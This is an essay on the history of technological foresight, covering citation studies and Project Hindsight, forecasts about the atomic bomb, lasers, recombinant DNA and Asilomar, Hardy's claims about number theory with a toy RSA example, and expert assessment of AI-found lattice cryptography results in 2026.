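In *The Dual Frontier*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2017) studied 4.8 million US patents and 32 million research articles rather than hand-picked examples. They measured the shortest chain of citations connecting each article to a patent. An article that a patent cites directly is at distance 1. An article that no patent cites, but that a distance-1 article cites, is at distance 2. They found that 61% of patents link back to at least one research article, and 80% of articles cited at least once link forward to a patent. The usual distance was between 2 and 4. Mathematics was among the fields furthest from patents, while computer science was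 much closer.

The 80% figure is weak evidence that most research turns out to be useful, and so weak support for Flexner, because a chain of citations does little to show that an invention depended on the original article. Authors cite papers for many reasons, including politeness, and after three or four steps the invention might have been exactly the same without the original article. A patent also doesn't prove that anyone used the invention. The distances are more informative than the percentage. At distance 3, two further papers stand between the research and the patent, so foreseeing the invention would often have meant guessing what at least two other groups of researchers would do next.

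### Long lags and many contributors

These studies reached different conclusions about who deserves the credit, but they all found that the lag between research and its use is usually long. Project Hindsight found that basic research aimed at a specific problem took about nine years to appear in a weapon, and that some undirected research took 20 years or more. The lags in computing fall between these two figures, and those in TRACES are longer.

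The length of each lag depends on where the investigator decides to start. Comroe and Dripps's chronology of the electrocardiogram, the recording of the heart's electrical activity, begins with electricity in ancient times, which would make the lag a couple of thousand years. These lags also exclude the time between a product's appearance and its wider effects. The dynamo, for example, took roughly forty years after its introduction to raise productivity in factories, so the full lag between research and its effects on society can be longer than any lag measured in these studies.

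They also agree that a technology depends on many separate advances. Hindsight's teams found between 100 and 150 contributions since 1945 for most systems, although they did not have time to examine them all. A better howitzer needed only five to seven advances, while the step from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50. *Project Hindsight*, Sherwin and Isenson's 1967 summary in *Science*, gives as its most significant finding that weapons outperformed their predecessors largely because of the combined effect of many innovations. Only 10% of those innovations existed when engineers designed the predecessors.

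This makes foresight difficult even for researchers who understand their own results well. A researcher who has made one of the 50 advances cannot know that the missile will work without some idea of the other 49, most of which may not have been made yet. It is easier to start from the missile and list what it needs, although the people who gave assurances about Lance got even that wrong.

### What the successes leave out

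Tracing cannot even show which kind of research is more productive, because it covers only research that succeeded. Suppose that scientists in some field produce 1,000 results, 10 of which lead to technologies. An investigator traces those 10 and finds that eight came from undirected research and two from directed research. This does not show that undirected research is four times as productive, because the investigator has not checked how many of the other 990 results came from each kind.

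| Undirected results among the 1,000 | Success rate of undirected research | Success rate of directed research |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 8 in 400, or 2% | 2 in 600, or 0.3% |
| 800 | 8 in 800, or 1% | 2 in 200, or 1% |
| 950 | 8 in 950, or 0.8% | 2 in 50, or 4% |

The tracing is identical in all three rows. Undirected research is six times as likely to succeed in the top row, equally likely in the middle one, and about a fifth as likely in the bottom one.

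The same goes for early predictions of usefulness. Suppose all 10 successes had come with one. A funder who backed every result with such a prediction would be right half the time if there were 20 such results, but only 1.1% of the time if there were 900.

Hindsight's final report makes this mistake when it suggests, as one possible conclusion, that a budget for research in mathematics and physical science should be about a tenth of the budget for weapons technology. It bases this ratio on the cost of the events and on the 9% of them that were science. Justifying the ratio would require knowing how much money had gone into science and technology that no weapon ever used.

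The report also describes several researchers whose colleagues knew about their work but doubted its merit. These researchers broke away, found new funding, and turned out to be right. In at least four cases, the rejected idea became a dominant technology. The report recommends that every field have more than one source of funding, which is sensible. But the teams could only find the outsiders who succeeded. There may have been many others whose colleagues were right to doubt them, in which case the experts' judgement was quite good.

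The authors knew that they had no control group, but replied that failure is extremely difficult to define. The Navaho missile, for example, never went into service, yet the research for it supplied a great deal of technology to other weapons. Researchers can avoid this difficulty by taking all the results that a group of scientists published in a given year, whatever became of them, and tracing each one forwards. Grant and colleagues mention a companion project that tried this on a small scale with medical research from 20 years earlier. People who train models to predict which papers will matter also need such data, because the training data must include failures for a model to distinguish them from successes. Forward tracing is slower and less rewarding because most results lead to nothing, which may be why it is much less common.

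## What physicists foresaw about the atomic bomb

The atomic bomb is probably the best-documented case of scientists foreseeing what research would lead to. Szilard kept his letters in folders marked "History", and all five major powers of the Second World War tried to build a bomb, so historians can compare what people expected at each stage with what happened.

### Before fission

People were speculating about atomic weapons before 1914. The chemist Frederick Soddy, who had studied radioactivity with Ernest Rutherford, told popular audiences that atoms held an enormous store of energy, and H. G. Wells drew on Soddy's work for his novel *The World Set Free*. Szilard (1968) recalled in *Reminiscences* that Wells put the discovery of artificial radioactivity in 1933, which was almost exactly right, and a world war with atomic bombs in 1956, which was eleven years late. Wells was less accurate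 about the weapons. AI Impacts' *Examples of early action on risks* (2016) points out that his bombs were small and burned indefinitely. The war in his novel also led to a world government, which the real war did not.

Szilard read Wells's novel in 1932 and regarded it only as fiction. It influenced him later, when he had thought of a way to release atomic energy and already knew from the book what that would mean.

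Most experts thought nobody would ever harness atomic energy. In September 1933 Rutherford, the leading atomic physicist of the time, told a scientific meeting that hoping for power from the transformation of atoms was "the merest moonshine". This was a fair judgement of the methods he knew, since physicists used far more energy firing particles at atoms than they got back. But he also thought people were unlikely ever to control atomic energy well enough to make money from it, which was a forecast about methods nobody had found yet. He may have been less dismissive in private, as Ord mentions evidence that he warned a minister in the War Office that nuclear energy might one day have a decisive effect on war.

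Szilard read about the speech in a newspaper and wondered whether Rutherford was wrong. Physicists had discovered the neutron, an uncharged particle in the atomic nucleus, only the year before. If an atom of some element released two neutrons when it absorbed one, those two could set off two more reactions, then four, then eight. After 67 doublings, there would be more than a hundred billion billion reactions.

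Szilard did not know which element, if any, would sustain a nuclear chain reaction. His patent claimed that if such a reaction existed, people could use it to release a lot of energy. Popper's argument allows this kind of conditional forecast. But the historian Alex Wellerstein, interviewed by Grace in *Interview with Alex Wellerstein*, explains that some of the reactions in the patent would have released no energy and others relied on unstable particles. He calls Szilard "half-crank and half-visionary", and sees no good reason why anyone in 1934 should have thought the idea workable.

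Szilard was much clearer about how the process could be used. When he offered the patent to the Admiralty in 1936, he wrote that it could contribute to bombs "very many thousand times more powerful than ordinary bombs", according to Katja Grace's study of his case, quoted by AI Impacts. He was right about that too, since the Hiroshima bomb had the energy of about 13,000 tons of TNT.

Later accounts can make it sound as if Szilard had also predicted fission. Hargittai, in *Leo Szilard*, describes him imagining a nucleus that splits into smaller parts and emits two neutrons. Wellerstein told Grace that Szilard was thinking of something more like artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes an ordinary atom radioactive. Szilard's own account may also reflect hindsight, since he recorded it about 25 years later.

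In 1934 Enrico Fermi's team in Rome fired neutrons at uranium and split some of the atoms, but thought they had made new, heavier elements. The chemist Ida Noddack suggested that year that the nucleus might be breaking into pieces, the process now called fission. She offered no proof, and her paper had little influence. Physicists expected a nucleus to gain or lose a particle or two, and did not imagine that it could break apart.

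By the end of 1934, Szilard had conceived of the chain reaction, Noddack had suggested fission, and Fermi had produced fission in an experiment without recognizing it. Nobody connected these, and doing so would still have required guessing that fission releases neutrons. Szilard spent years testing the wrong elements. His first candidate was beryllium, which looked promising only because physicists were using an incorrect figure for the mass of helium. On 21 December 1938, he wrote to the Admiralty to withdraw his patent because he could not make the process work. Hahn discovered fission that month, and in January Szilard sent a telegram to cancel the withdrawal.

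### After fission

Szilard heard the news from the physicist Eugene Wigner in early January 1939 and saw at once that the fragments ought to emit neutrons. Ord counts five people who thought of the chain reaction. Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau did so before the news, and Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris and Robert Oppenheimer in California did so within about a week after it. The rate rose several hundredfold, from two people in six years to three in about a week. These numbers are tiny, and Ord could only count people who left some record. But even if ten more physicists had thought of it earlier and kept quiet, the rate would still have risen about eightyfold.

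Before fission was discovered, foreseeing a chain reaction took unusual imagination and a willingness to look foolish, but afterwards a good physicist could do it in a few days. Szilard's five years of thinking gave him only a short head start, and he lost most of it when he fell ill with a cold. He had wanted to ask Fermi to keep the idea secret, but he spent a week or more in bed, and by the time he recovered, Fermi had discussed it at a meeting in Washington.

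Enrico Fermi thought a chain reaction was possible but unlikely. When the physicist Isidor Rabi asked him what he meant by a "remote possibility", Fermi said ten per cent. Rabi replied that ten per cent was not remote if they might die of it. Fermi later led the work on the first reactor, which produced a chain reaction. His estimate is one of the few numerical forecasts from the period that anyone remembers. It would get a poor Brier score of 0.81, although a single forecast can't show that someone is badly calibrated.

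In March Szilard and a colleague, Walter Zinn, resolved the uncertainty about neutrons by detecting them in one afternoon, using radium that Szilard had rented with a borrowed $2,000. Joliot-Curie's team published similar results in March and April. On 29 April the *New York Times* ran an article on the possibility of huge fission explosions, and German officials held a secret meeting about fission the same day. Wellerstein (2014), in *Death dust, 1941*, says one of the biggest misconceptions about the bomb is that nobody outside secret circles had thought of nuclear weapons before Hiroshima.

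### How good the estimates were

Physicists now agreed that a bomb was conceivable, but not that anyone could build one. That depended on how much uranium it would need. In May 1939 Francis Perrin, an associate of Joliot-Curie, published an estimate of 44 tons. In February 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, two refugees from Germany working in Britain, estimated that "a pound or two" would be enough if someone first separated out uranium-235, a rare form that makes up 0.7% of natural uranium. Perrin's figure was hundreds of times too high and theirs was far too low, but theirs was close enough to show that an aircraft might carry such a weapon, and it led the British government to set up the MAUD committee to investigate.

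The committee reported in July 1941. Vannevar Bush, who ran American wartime research, made his own forecasts in late 1942, while asking for money to produce bombs. The outcomes below come from Ord and from Wellerstein's interview with Grace.

| What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy of the explosion | MAUD: 3,600 tons of TNT | About 13,000 tons | Too low by a factor of almost 4 |
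| Cost of the uranium-235 plant | MAUD: $20 million | At least $870 million | Too low by a factor of over 40 |
| Running cost per bomb | MAUD: $1.4 million | About $97 million | Too low by a factor of about 70 |
| Cost of the whole project | Bush: $400 million | About $2 billion | Too low by a factor of 5 |
| Start of production | Bush: around the end of 1944 | July 1945 | About half a year early |

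The committee's estimate of the explosion's energy was good enough for military planning. It was off partly because the Americans used five or six times as much uranium as the committee had expected. The extra uranium also explains part of the error in running costs, but the committee's estimate per pound of uranium was still wrong by a factor of more than ten. The committee could calculate the energy from physics, but the cost depended on industrial processes that nobody had tried on anything like that scale. Bush's forecasts were more accurate, but he made them more than a year later. Wellerstein considers Bush's accuracy about the date partly a coincidence, because the project did not go quite as Bush had planned.

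Niels Bohr, one of the world's most respected physicists, overestimated the industrial effort a bomb would require. In 1939 he said that nobody could make one without turning the United States into "one huge factory". When he later saw the American plants, he joked that he had been right, but at its peak the Manhattan Project used about 0.4% of the country's output and 0.2% of its workers.

In 1941 American scientists thought a bomb was probably too difficult to be worth the effort, but the British committee's report changed Bush's mind. The committee's cost estimate was too low, but it may have been more useful than an accurate one, because Bush might have been harder to persuade if the predicted cost had been forty times higher.

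Frisch and Peierls also warned in their memorandum that the bomb's radioactivity would kill people who entered the area days after the blast, and that the wind might carry it far enough to kill people several miles away. Part of the memorandum appears in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Seeing a Super-Bomb*.

In 1942 Edward Teller realized that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. He and his colleagues did further calculations and correctly concluded that it could not. But in 1954, after years of work and many tests, American scientists made a mistaken assumption about the fuel of a hydrogen bomb, and it exploded with three times the energy they had predicted. Ord argues that if such an error was possible in 1954, the scientists of 1942 should not have been more than 99% sure of their calculation, which is far too low a standard when an error could end the world.

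### What they expected people to do

Szilard, Einstein, Frisch and many other physicists feared that Germany would get the bomb first. This was the forecast that mattered most to them, and it was wrong. The fear was reasonable, because Germany had discovered fission and started its project early, but its programme never came close to producing a bomb. Einstein said after the war that he "would have done nothing" if he had known the Germans would fail.

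Physicists did better at predicting an arms race. In 1944 Bohr wanted the Allies to tell the Soviet Union about the bomb before using it, hoping to avoid one. In spring 1945 Szilard wrote a memorandum for the president warning of a nuclear arms race with Russia and proposing international controls. Bush gave President Truman a similar warning that September. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in 1949, Britain in 1952, France in 1960 and China in 1964. The race slowed after the Cold War, but Glaser reports in *How Scientists and Engineers Can Help Shape Technologies* (2025) that the number of nuclear weapons is rising again.

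Szilard had good reasons for this forecast. In 1945 James Byrnes, soon to be secretary of state, told him that Russia had no uranium, citing General Leslie Groves, the head of the bomb project. Szilard answered that people had looked only for rich ores, because they were mining for radium. He said that a bomb programme could use poor ores, and that so large a country was very unlikely to have none.

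The physicists were much less sure how any particular decision would affect the arms race. Hargittai describes how Szilard told Bush in January 1944 that governments were unlikely to agree to control uranium unless atomic bombs had been used in the war and the public had seen what they did. By mid-1945 he was arguing that dropping them on Japan might start the race. Because these predictions were opposite, one of them could be cited as evidence that he foresaw the effect of Hiroshima, whatever that effect was. The scientists who signed his petition against using the bomb also disagreed. Some feared that using it would provoke Russia, while others thought that hiding it would make other countries distrustful.

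Szilard also expected that the world would have to live under one government. He thought the best political forecast came from Joseph Weiner, a government official rather than a physicist, at a conference in Chicago soon after the war. Weiner predicted that there would be no preventive war and no agreement on inspection, that America would have the only bombs for some years, and that the Soviet Union would then get its own and a new balance would emerge. Szilard recalled this years later and may have made the forecast sound more accurate than it was.

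### Why foresight changed so little

Katja Grace used documents and interviews to check the popular story that Szilard foresaw the atomic bomb and managed to reduce the danger, in a study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). She concluded that his main predictions were right, including that a chain reaction was possible and could produce an enormously powerful bomb. She also credited him with predicting that such bombs could play a critical role in the war with Germany, which seems generous, because Germany surrendered two months before the first bomb test.

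Grace found much less evidence that his predictions changed events:

- The patent neither kept the technology secret nor interested the military. Its purpose is itself in doubt. Szilard said he wanted to keep the idea from becoming public, while Wellerstein thinks he wanted the government to fund research.
- His campaign for secrecy persuaded many physicists to withhold results, but Joliot-Curie refused, and his paper prompted several countries to start weapons programmes. Overall the campaign probably slowed the German project, though that may not have mattered, because the project was failing for other reasons.
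- The letter that Szilard and Einstein sent to Roosevelt led to a committee on uranium, but the committee does not seem to have caused the later acceleration of the American programme.

Wellerstein doubts that the letter changed the date of the bomb by much. Ord credits Szilard with the largest role in getting the American government involved. But by Ord's own figures, the government spent only $15 million on the effort in the three years after the letter, less than a hundredth of what it spent in the next three.

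Attempts to restrain the use of the bomb were even less successful. Roosevelt liked Bohr's plan, but Churchill rejected it at once. Szilard arranged to see Eleanor Roosevelt, hoping to get his memorandum to the president, but the president died before the appointment. Byrnes told Szilard that Congress would want to know what it had got for the $2 billion spent on developing the bomb. In July 1945 Szilard sent a petition with 70 signatures through official channels, but it never reached Truman.

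Scientists had little say over policy partly because Roosevelt wanted it that way, and Bush told them on Roosevelt's behalf not to discuss it. Poor access only partly explains their failure, since Bush had plenty of access, foresaw the arms race and lobbied hard for international control, and he failed too. Control would have needed Soviet agreement, and even with hindsight Ord cannot say whether Bohr's plan would have worked. Governments eventually paid for the bomb because it offered them an advantage, but heeding the same physicists' warnings would have meant giving up an advantage.

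### How typical the case is

AI Impacts treats Szilard's patent as a reasonably good example of early action on a new and speculative danger that most experts did not take seriously, but the case may be a poor guide to foresight about research in general. An explosive has an obvious use, so nobody had to predict demand for it. After 1938, physicists and engineers knew how to work on most of the remaining problems, and the war gave governments a reason to spend whatever was needed. As a result, it took only six and a half years to get from the discovery of fission to a working bomb. In peacetime, the physicists who thought the bomb would be left to the next generation might have been right.

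Szilard was unusual as well. By his own account, he moved his savings out of Germany in 1930, and in 1933 he took a train to Vienna one day before the Nazis began stopping passengers at the border. He told friends he would move to New York one year before war broke out, and he arrived 20 months before it did. But these successes come from his own memory, and he was wrong about other things. After the war, for example, he thought people might use nuclear explosions to make Siberian rivers flow south and irrigate central Asia, according to Hargittai.

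Ord warns against relying too heavily on this one case and suggests also studying technologies that developed with less urgency, such as semiconductors. The case also draws attention because Szilard's idea worked, while inventors between the wars offered the British government "death rays" that never worked. An official judging Szilard's patent in 1936 could have seen that he was a serious physicist, but Rutherford, also a serious physicist, had called the idea moonshine.

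## What was foreseen about lasers, recombinant DNA and number theory

The atomic bomb had one obvious use, and a war sped up its development. Lasers and recombinant DNA developed mostly in peacetime and turned out to have many uses. Number theory went without important uses for so long that the mathematician G. H. Hardy took comfort in its uselessness.

### The laser

A laser depends on stimulated emission, which Einstein described in 1916. Light of the right wavelength can make an atom that holds extra energy release more light of the same wavelength, in step with the first. If enough atoms in a material hold extra energy, light grows stronger as it passes through. According to *Bright Idea*, an online exhibit by the American Institute of Physics, scientists already had the theory and the optical techniques to build a laser in the 1930s, but nobody put them together. Charles Townes and his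 students at Columbia University first used the effect in the early 1950s, in a microwave device they called a maser. The physicist Byron Roe reports in *We Need Undirected Research* (2014) that Niels Bohr and Isidor Rabi told Townes he was wasting his time, but his source is a newspaper article published half a century later.

What came next is better documented, because Townes and one of his rivals kept dated notebooks. The historian Joan Lisa Bromberg used such records in *The Birth of the Laser* (1988). In September 1957 Townes worked through the equations and saw that a maser would probably be easier to build for visible light than for infrared, although physicists generally believed that shorter wavelengths would make it harder. He and Arthur Schawlow of Bell Labs, the research arm of the telephone company AT&T, published their calculations in December 1958. They showed that the device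 would not need an impractical amount of power, and that a mirror at each end would keep the light travelling back and forth along one line.

Schawlow and Townes were right that a laser was feasible, but the potassium vapour in their worked example darkened its glass tube and attacked the seals. Schawlow also thought that pink ruby would not work, and another physicist's measurement, which put its efficiency at only about 1%, seemed to confirm this. Theodore Maiman of Hughes Research Laboratories distrusted the measurement, and in 1960 he made the first working laser out of pink ruby. By the end of that year there were five kinds of laser.

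The 1958 paper was about how to make a laser, but people already had many uses in mind. When Townes applied to the Air Force for money that July, he mentioned studying spectra and measuring lengths. Gordon Gould, a graduate student at Columbia, had gone much further in November 1957. His notebook listed radar, communication and photochemistry, among other uses. He was most excited about focusing the beam on heavy water, which might get hot enough for nuclear fusion. In 2022, researchers in California got more energy out of a fusion reaction than their lasers had delivered to the target. The Pentagon's research agency was interested in beam weapons and gave Gould's employer $999,000, though the company had asked for only $300,000.

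Communication was probably the most widely expected use of lasers. Rudolf Kompfner, a research manager at Bell Labs, thought laser communication was the likely next step after satellites. In July 1961 the trade publication *Lenkurt Demodulator* said that masers and lasers were opening up more bandwidth than all existing communications services combined.

A well-known story on the other side, told in Kevin Anderson's *Being Coherent* (1988), is that the Bell Labs patent office at first took no interest in the laser because light waves "had never been of any importance to communications". Anderson was writing thirty years later and gives no source for the quotation. If the patent office did say this, it soon changed its mind, since Bromberg notes that AT&T had filed for a patent by August 1958. The patent, granted in 1960, had "communication" in its title, according to EE World's *Today in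 engineering history the laser is patented*.

After Maiman's success, people called the laser "a solution looking for a problem", a remark that Townes's *The first laser* repeats and that others usually credit to Maiman's assistant, Irnee D'Haenens. The remark was a fair description of what lasers could do in the early 1960s, but it was wrong as history, because Gould had listed uses for the laser before anyone had built one. In a talk of October 1963, printed as *Lasers and Coherent Light* (1964), Schawlow said that the devices were "not yet closely tied to specific applications", which he admitted was discouraging for people who had some in mind. The practical uses he could cite were modest, such as aligning optical instruments and pointing at slides. He also described how four gas lasers arranged in a square could sense rotation, and airliners later navigated with instruments based on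 the same principle.

Doctors in New York used a laser on a patient's retina in 1961, a year after Maiman's success. Eye doctors had already been treating retinas with focused sunlight and then with powerful lamps, so they knew what to do with a better source of light. Communication had to wait for optical fibre, as Rosenberg noted, because cloud and rain block a beam sent through the air. Corning first made fibre clear enough for long distances in 1970, and telephone companies began sending ordinary calls through it in 1977. Supermarkets started scanning barcodes with lasers in 1974, and the compact disc followed in 1982. Neither was on Gould's list or in Schawlow's talk, and both depended on cheap electronics.

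People foresaw the general kind of several laser uses, missed others, and expected laser communication too soon. Some of their claims also went too far. Anderson quotes a science writer who reported in 1966 that medical scientists were worried about exaggerated stories of cancer cures. In 1988, Anderson thought that many of the miraculous stories had come true. Surgeons do remove some tumours with lasers, but lasers have not become a general cure for cancer.

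In *Quantum Electronics and Surprise in Development of Technology* (1968), Townes argued that people foresee the practical results of science too poorly to base research plans on their forecasts, at least over ten years or more. This seems too strong, since in his own field Kompfner and others were expecting something like fibre communication nearly twenty years before it arrived. Bromberg gives a plausible reason for their success. By the 1950s, American physicists moved constantly between universities, companies and military committees. Hertz had left the development of radio to Marconi, but she thinks a modern Hertz would see the scientific, commercial and military possibilities at once.

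### Recombinant DNA

In November 1973 Stanley Cohen of Stanford, Herbert Boyer of the University of California and two colleagues published a way to move genes between organisms. They used an enzyme that cuts DNA wherever a particular sequence occurs and leaves ends that stick to any other DNA cut in the same way. With it they cut up plasmids, the small loops of DNA that bacteria carry besides their chromosome. They joined pieces from two plasmids and put the new loop into the gut bacterium *E. coli*. The bacteria copied the loop as they multiplied, and resisted two antibiotics because each piece carried a gene for resistance to one of them. In 1974 the team and others showed that *E. coli* would copy frog DNA too.

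An essay from the Hoover Institution calls recombinant DNA the quintessential example of serendipity in basic research, because it combined largely unrelated work on enzymes, separating molecules and bacterial genetics. The essay describes the significance of such research as completely unsuspected at the time. That may be true of the separate pieces, but once somebody had combined them, people saw uses for the result within months.

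The 1973 paper ended by suggesting that the method could insert genes from higher organisms into bacteria. The following year Cohen and his colleague Annie Chang proposed giving *E. coli* the ability to make antibiotics or to photosynthesise. When the *New York Times* reported the frog experiment in May 1974, it quoted the geneticist Joshua Lederberg, who thought the technique might change how drug companies made insulin and antibiotics. Boyer co-founded Genentech in 1976, and human insulin from bacteria went on sale in the United States in 1982. Until then, people with diabetes had relied on insulin from pigs and cattle.

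Cohen was less accurate about timing, if a later recollection is right. Niels Reimers, who handled Stanford's patents, remembered him saying in 1974 that commercial use might be twenty years away, but it took eight years.

The essay also cites hybridomas, immortal cells that produce a single antibody. It says that their inventors, Georges Köhler and César Milstein, mainly wanted to study mutation and antibody diversity, and that the cells turned out to be useful for diagnostic tests and cancer drugs. But the pair's 1975 paper ends, "Such cultures could be valuable for medical and industrial use."

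Biologists considered the dangers of recombinant DNA before they considered using it to make insulin. Paul Berg of Stanford had planned to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, but dropped the plan after a colleague objected in 1971. In July 1974 Berg and ten others, including Cohen and Boyer, published a letter in *Science* asking researchers everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment: those that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and those that would give them DNA from animal viruses. They worried that altered bacteria might escape and spread, since *E. coli* lives in the human gut. They wrote that their concern was about "potential rather than demonstrated risk".

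About 140 people met at Asilomar in California in February 1975 to decide what to do. They agreed that a few experiments should wait but that most of the research should go ahead, with precautions that depended on the estimated danger, such as sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. The organisers wrote in their published summary that there was every reason to expect practical uses, that large-scale use of the method in industry, medicine and agriculture might cause serious problems, and that many of the hazards might prove smaller than people then suspected.

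No epidemic followed. Berg wrote in *Nature* in 2008 that researchers had done countless experiments since Asilomar without any known harm to public health. People still disagree about whether that is because the scientists were careful or the experiments were never very dangerous.

The best evidence that recombinant DNA experiments were harmless is that no accidents followed when the precautions were relaxed. Between 1978 and the early 1980s the National Institutes of Health loosened its rules for most experiments, while the number of experiments grew enormously. If caution had been preventing accidents, some should have appeared then. American government scientists also reported in 1979 that bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse virus were far less infectious to mice than the virus itself. James Watson came to regret signing the 1974 letter.

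This argument works well for ordinary experiments. If a million of them caused no accident, and each carried the same independent risk, we could be 95% confident that the risk was below about three in a million, because (1 − 0.000003)^1,000,000 is about 5%. But the rules were relaxed only for some experiments. American rules still require special approval for cloning the genes for the most potent toxins, so we have little evidence of what would have happened if everyone had been free to do that. At least some of the worry in 1974 was reasonable. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had added a single gene to mousepox, hoping to make mice infertile, and had produced a virus that killed even some vaccinated mice.

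The scientists of 1975 discussed accidents but deliberately kept biological weapons off the agenda, although weapons may have been the danger that mattered most. That decade, the Soviet Union was secretly building up a programme that used genetic engineering to develop weapons, including antibiotic-resistant bacteria. When about 300 people met at Asilomar for the fiftieth anniversary in February 2025, the organisers made weapons one of the main subjects. The participants also discussed mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image versions of life's molecules. Scientists had warned against making these a couple of months earlier, although nobody was yet close to being able to. That warning came at a much earlier stage of research than Berg's in 1974, when the technique already worked.

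Most of the conflict over recombinant DNA has been about food and ownership rather than escaped bacteria. Farmers began growing modified soybeans and maize on a large scale in 1996, and many European shoppers refused to eat them. Courts had to decide whether anyone could own a living thing. The 1975 Asilomar summary statement warned of possible problems in agriculture and industry, but it dealt with biological hazards, not trust or ownership.

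### Hardy and the uselessness of number theory

In *A Mathematician's Apology* (1940), Hardy wrote that nobody had yet discovered "any warlike purpose" for number theory or relativity, and that it seemed very unlikely that anyone would "for many years". He admitted elsewhere in the book that time might change things, since nobody had foreseen the uses physicists would find for matrices and groups, but people often remember him as claiming that nobody would ever find a warlike use for either subject. He had reason to hope he was right, because he hated war and his book was partly a defence of having spent his life on pure mathematics.

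He was unlucky about relativity, because by the time his book came out, the British government was already studying whether a uranium bomb was possible. How far the bomb counts as an application of relativity is debatable. Einstein's theory explains how much energy is released when mass is lost, but chemists discovered fission, and physicists could measure the energy directly. Satellite navigation is a clearer example. The American military launched the first GPS satellite in 1978 and uses the system to guide missiles. Clocks in the satellites gain about 38 millionths of a second a day on clocks on the ground, as relativity predicts, and without a correction, positions would soon be wrong by kilometres.

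He did better with number theory, although others had already noticed what would make it useful. In 1874 the economist William Stanley Jevons challenged readers to find the two numbers whose product is 8,616,460,799 (89,681 and 96,079), and thought nobody but himself would ever know them. Jevons had seen that multiplying two primes is easy and recovering them is hard. The cipher that Rivest, Shamir and Adleman published in 1978 is based on this difference. In 1929 the mathematician Lester Hill designed a cipher that used algebra and remainders after division. A year after Hardy's book, Abraham Adrian Albert told the American Mathematical Society that it was hardly an exaggeration to call abstract cryptography identical with abstract mathematics.

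What nobody seems to have imagined in 1940 was a cipher whose encryption key anyone could know. Here is how the 1978 version works, with numbers far too small to be safe:

1. Choose two primes, 5 and 11, and multiply them to get 55. Publish 55 and a second number, 3.
2. To send the message 2, somebody calculates 2³, which is 8, and sends that.
3. The owner knows that 55 is 5 × 11, and can use (5 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 40 to find a secret number, 27. It works because 3 × 27 is 81, which leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 40.
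4. The owner raises 8 to the power 27, divides by 55 and takes the remainder, which is 2, the original message.

The last step always recovers the message because of a theorem Leonhard Euler proved in the eighteenth century. An eavesdropper who could factor 55 could find 27 just as easily, so real keys use primes hundreds of digits long.

Clifford Cocks of GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, had found essentially the same method in 1973, after his colleague James Ellis suggested that such a cipher might exist. The agency kept it secret until 1997. So number theory got its first important "warlike" use, or at least a use by people who worked for the military, 33 years after Hardy's book, which makes his "many years" a reasonable forecast.

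Rivest and his colleagues foresaw a use for their method. They opened their paper with the coming era of electronic mail, and wanted people to be able to sign messages as well as keep them private. Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman had already publicly asked for such a method in 1976. The method didn't protect everyday online shopping until the mid-1990s, when the public started using the web.

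Hardy was more clearly wrong about his own work when he wrote that no discovery of his had made, or was likely to make, the least difference to the world. In 1908 he had sent *Science* a short letter about inheritance, and geneticists still use the result to estimate how many people carry a faulty gene without being ill. If one baby in 10,000 has a disease that requires two faulty copies of a gene, then under standard assumptions the faulty version makes up 1% of all copies, and about one person in fifty is a healthy carrier. Hardy considered the letter elementary because he judged it by its mathematical depth, which has very little to do with usefulness.

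### The lattice results of 2026

In November 2026, people assessed the consequences of new mathematics about lattices almost as soon as it appeared. These lattices are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Large quantum computers could break RSA, the 1978 cipher, so NIST, the American standards agency, has approved replacements. Some of these rely on the difficulty of finding the lattice point nearest to a given position. To save space, they use lattices with a repeating algebraic structure, which might also help an attacker.

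On 30 November the AI company Anthropic published four papers of results found by an internal version of its model Claude. One described a new quantum attack on structured lattices, and the other three supported the security of lattice systems (Martin, *AI ‘encryption-breaking’ discovery is not a threat, cryptographers say*, 2026). The same day, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of experts, concluded in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack was nowhere near breaking the American standards and that organisations should carry on adopting them. On 3 December NIST (2026) said it remained confident in its standards.

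According to the panel, the attack needs far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations against even the smallest approved versions. The attack matters in theory because the number of steps it needs grows slowly as the lattice gets larger. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an old attack takes 2ⁿ steps, where *n* is the size of each structured block in the lattice, and a new one takes 2 to the power 20 × (log₂ *n*)². The new attack is much faster when *n* is 4,096, at 2²⁸⁸⁰ steps against 2⁴⁰⁹⁶, but much slower when *n* is 256, at 2¹²⁸⁰ against 2²⁵⁶. The two main lattice standards keep *n* at 256 and add more blocks for extra security, so they avoid the sizes at which an attack like this would work best.

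The panel could reach a verdict so quickly because the application already existed. Keegan Ryan, in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results* (2026), notes that Chrome, Safari, Signal and iMessage already used one of the standards. The panel knew which systems were at stake, how large their lattices were and how much computation the best earlier attacks would need. They only had to estimate the same figure for the new attack, which they did with help from AI models. Someone asked in 1940 about the consequences of a theorem on primes would first have had to imagine the computer, the public key and the online shop. Assessing attacks is also part of cryptographers' ordinary work. Knodel (2026), in *How to Respond Not if but When*, notes that they expect the systems they design to become obsolete one day, and that weakening an assumption does not necessarily break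 a system built on it.

The assessment took longer than the dates suggest, because Anthropic had shared the results with several panel members on 16 November. It was also a judgement about the present. Ryan expected it to take "weeks or months" to work out what the results meant for the standards, and the panel thought someone would probably improve the attack soon. Whether a better version will threaten real systems is an ordinary forecasting question that nobody has answered yet.

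Experts also need to be able to read the research to assess it quickly. According to Matishak and Martin (2026) in *Feds*, American security agencies announced on 2 December that AI companies had privately disclosed other discoveries. The agencies said these affect some cryptography now in use but pose no "immediate and widespread threat". Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, points out that NIST's expression of confidence does not seem to cover these discoveries. Outsiders had to use hints in official guidance and anonymous sources to guess which ciphers were affected.

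### Comparing the cases

| | Laser, from 1958 | Recombinant DNA, from 1973 | Number theory, as seen in 1940 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feasibility | Foreseen, though not with the right material | Already shown by the first experiments | Jevons had noticed the key property, but nobody had thought of a public key |
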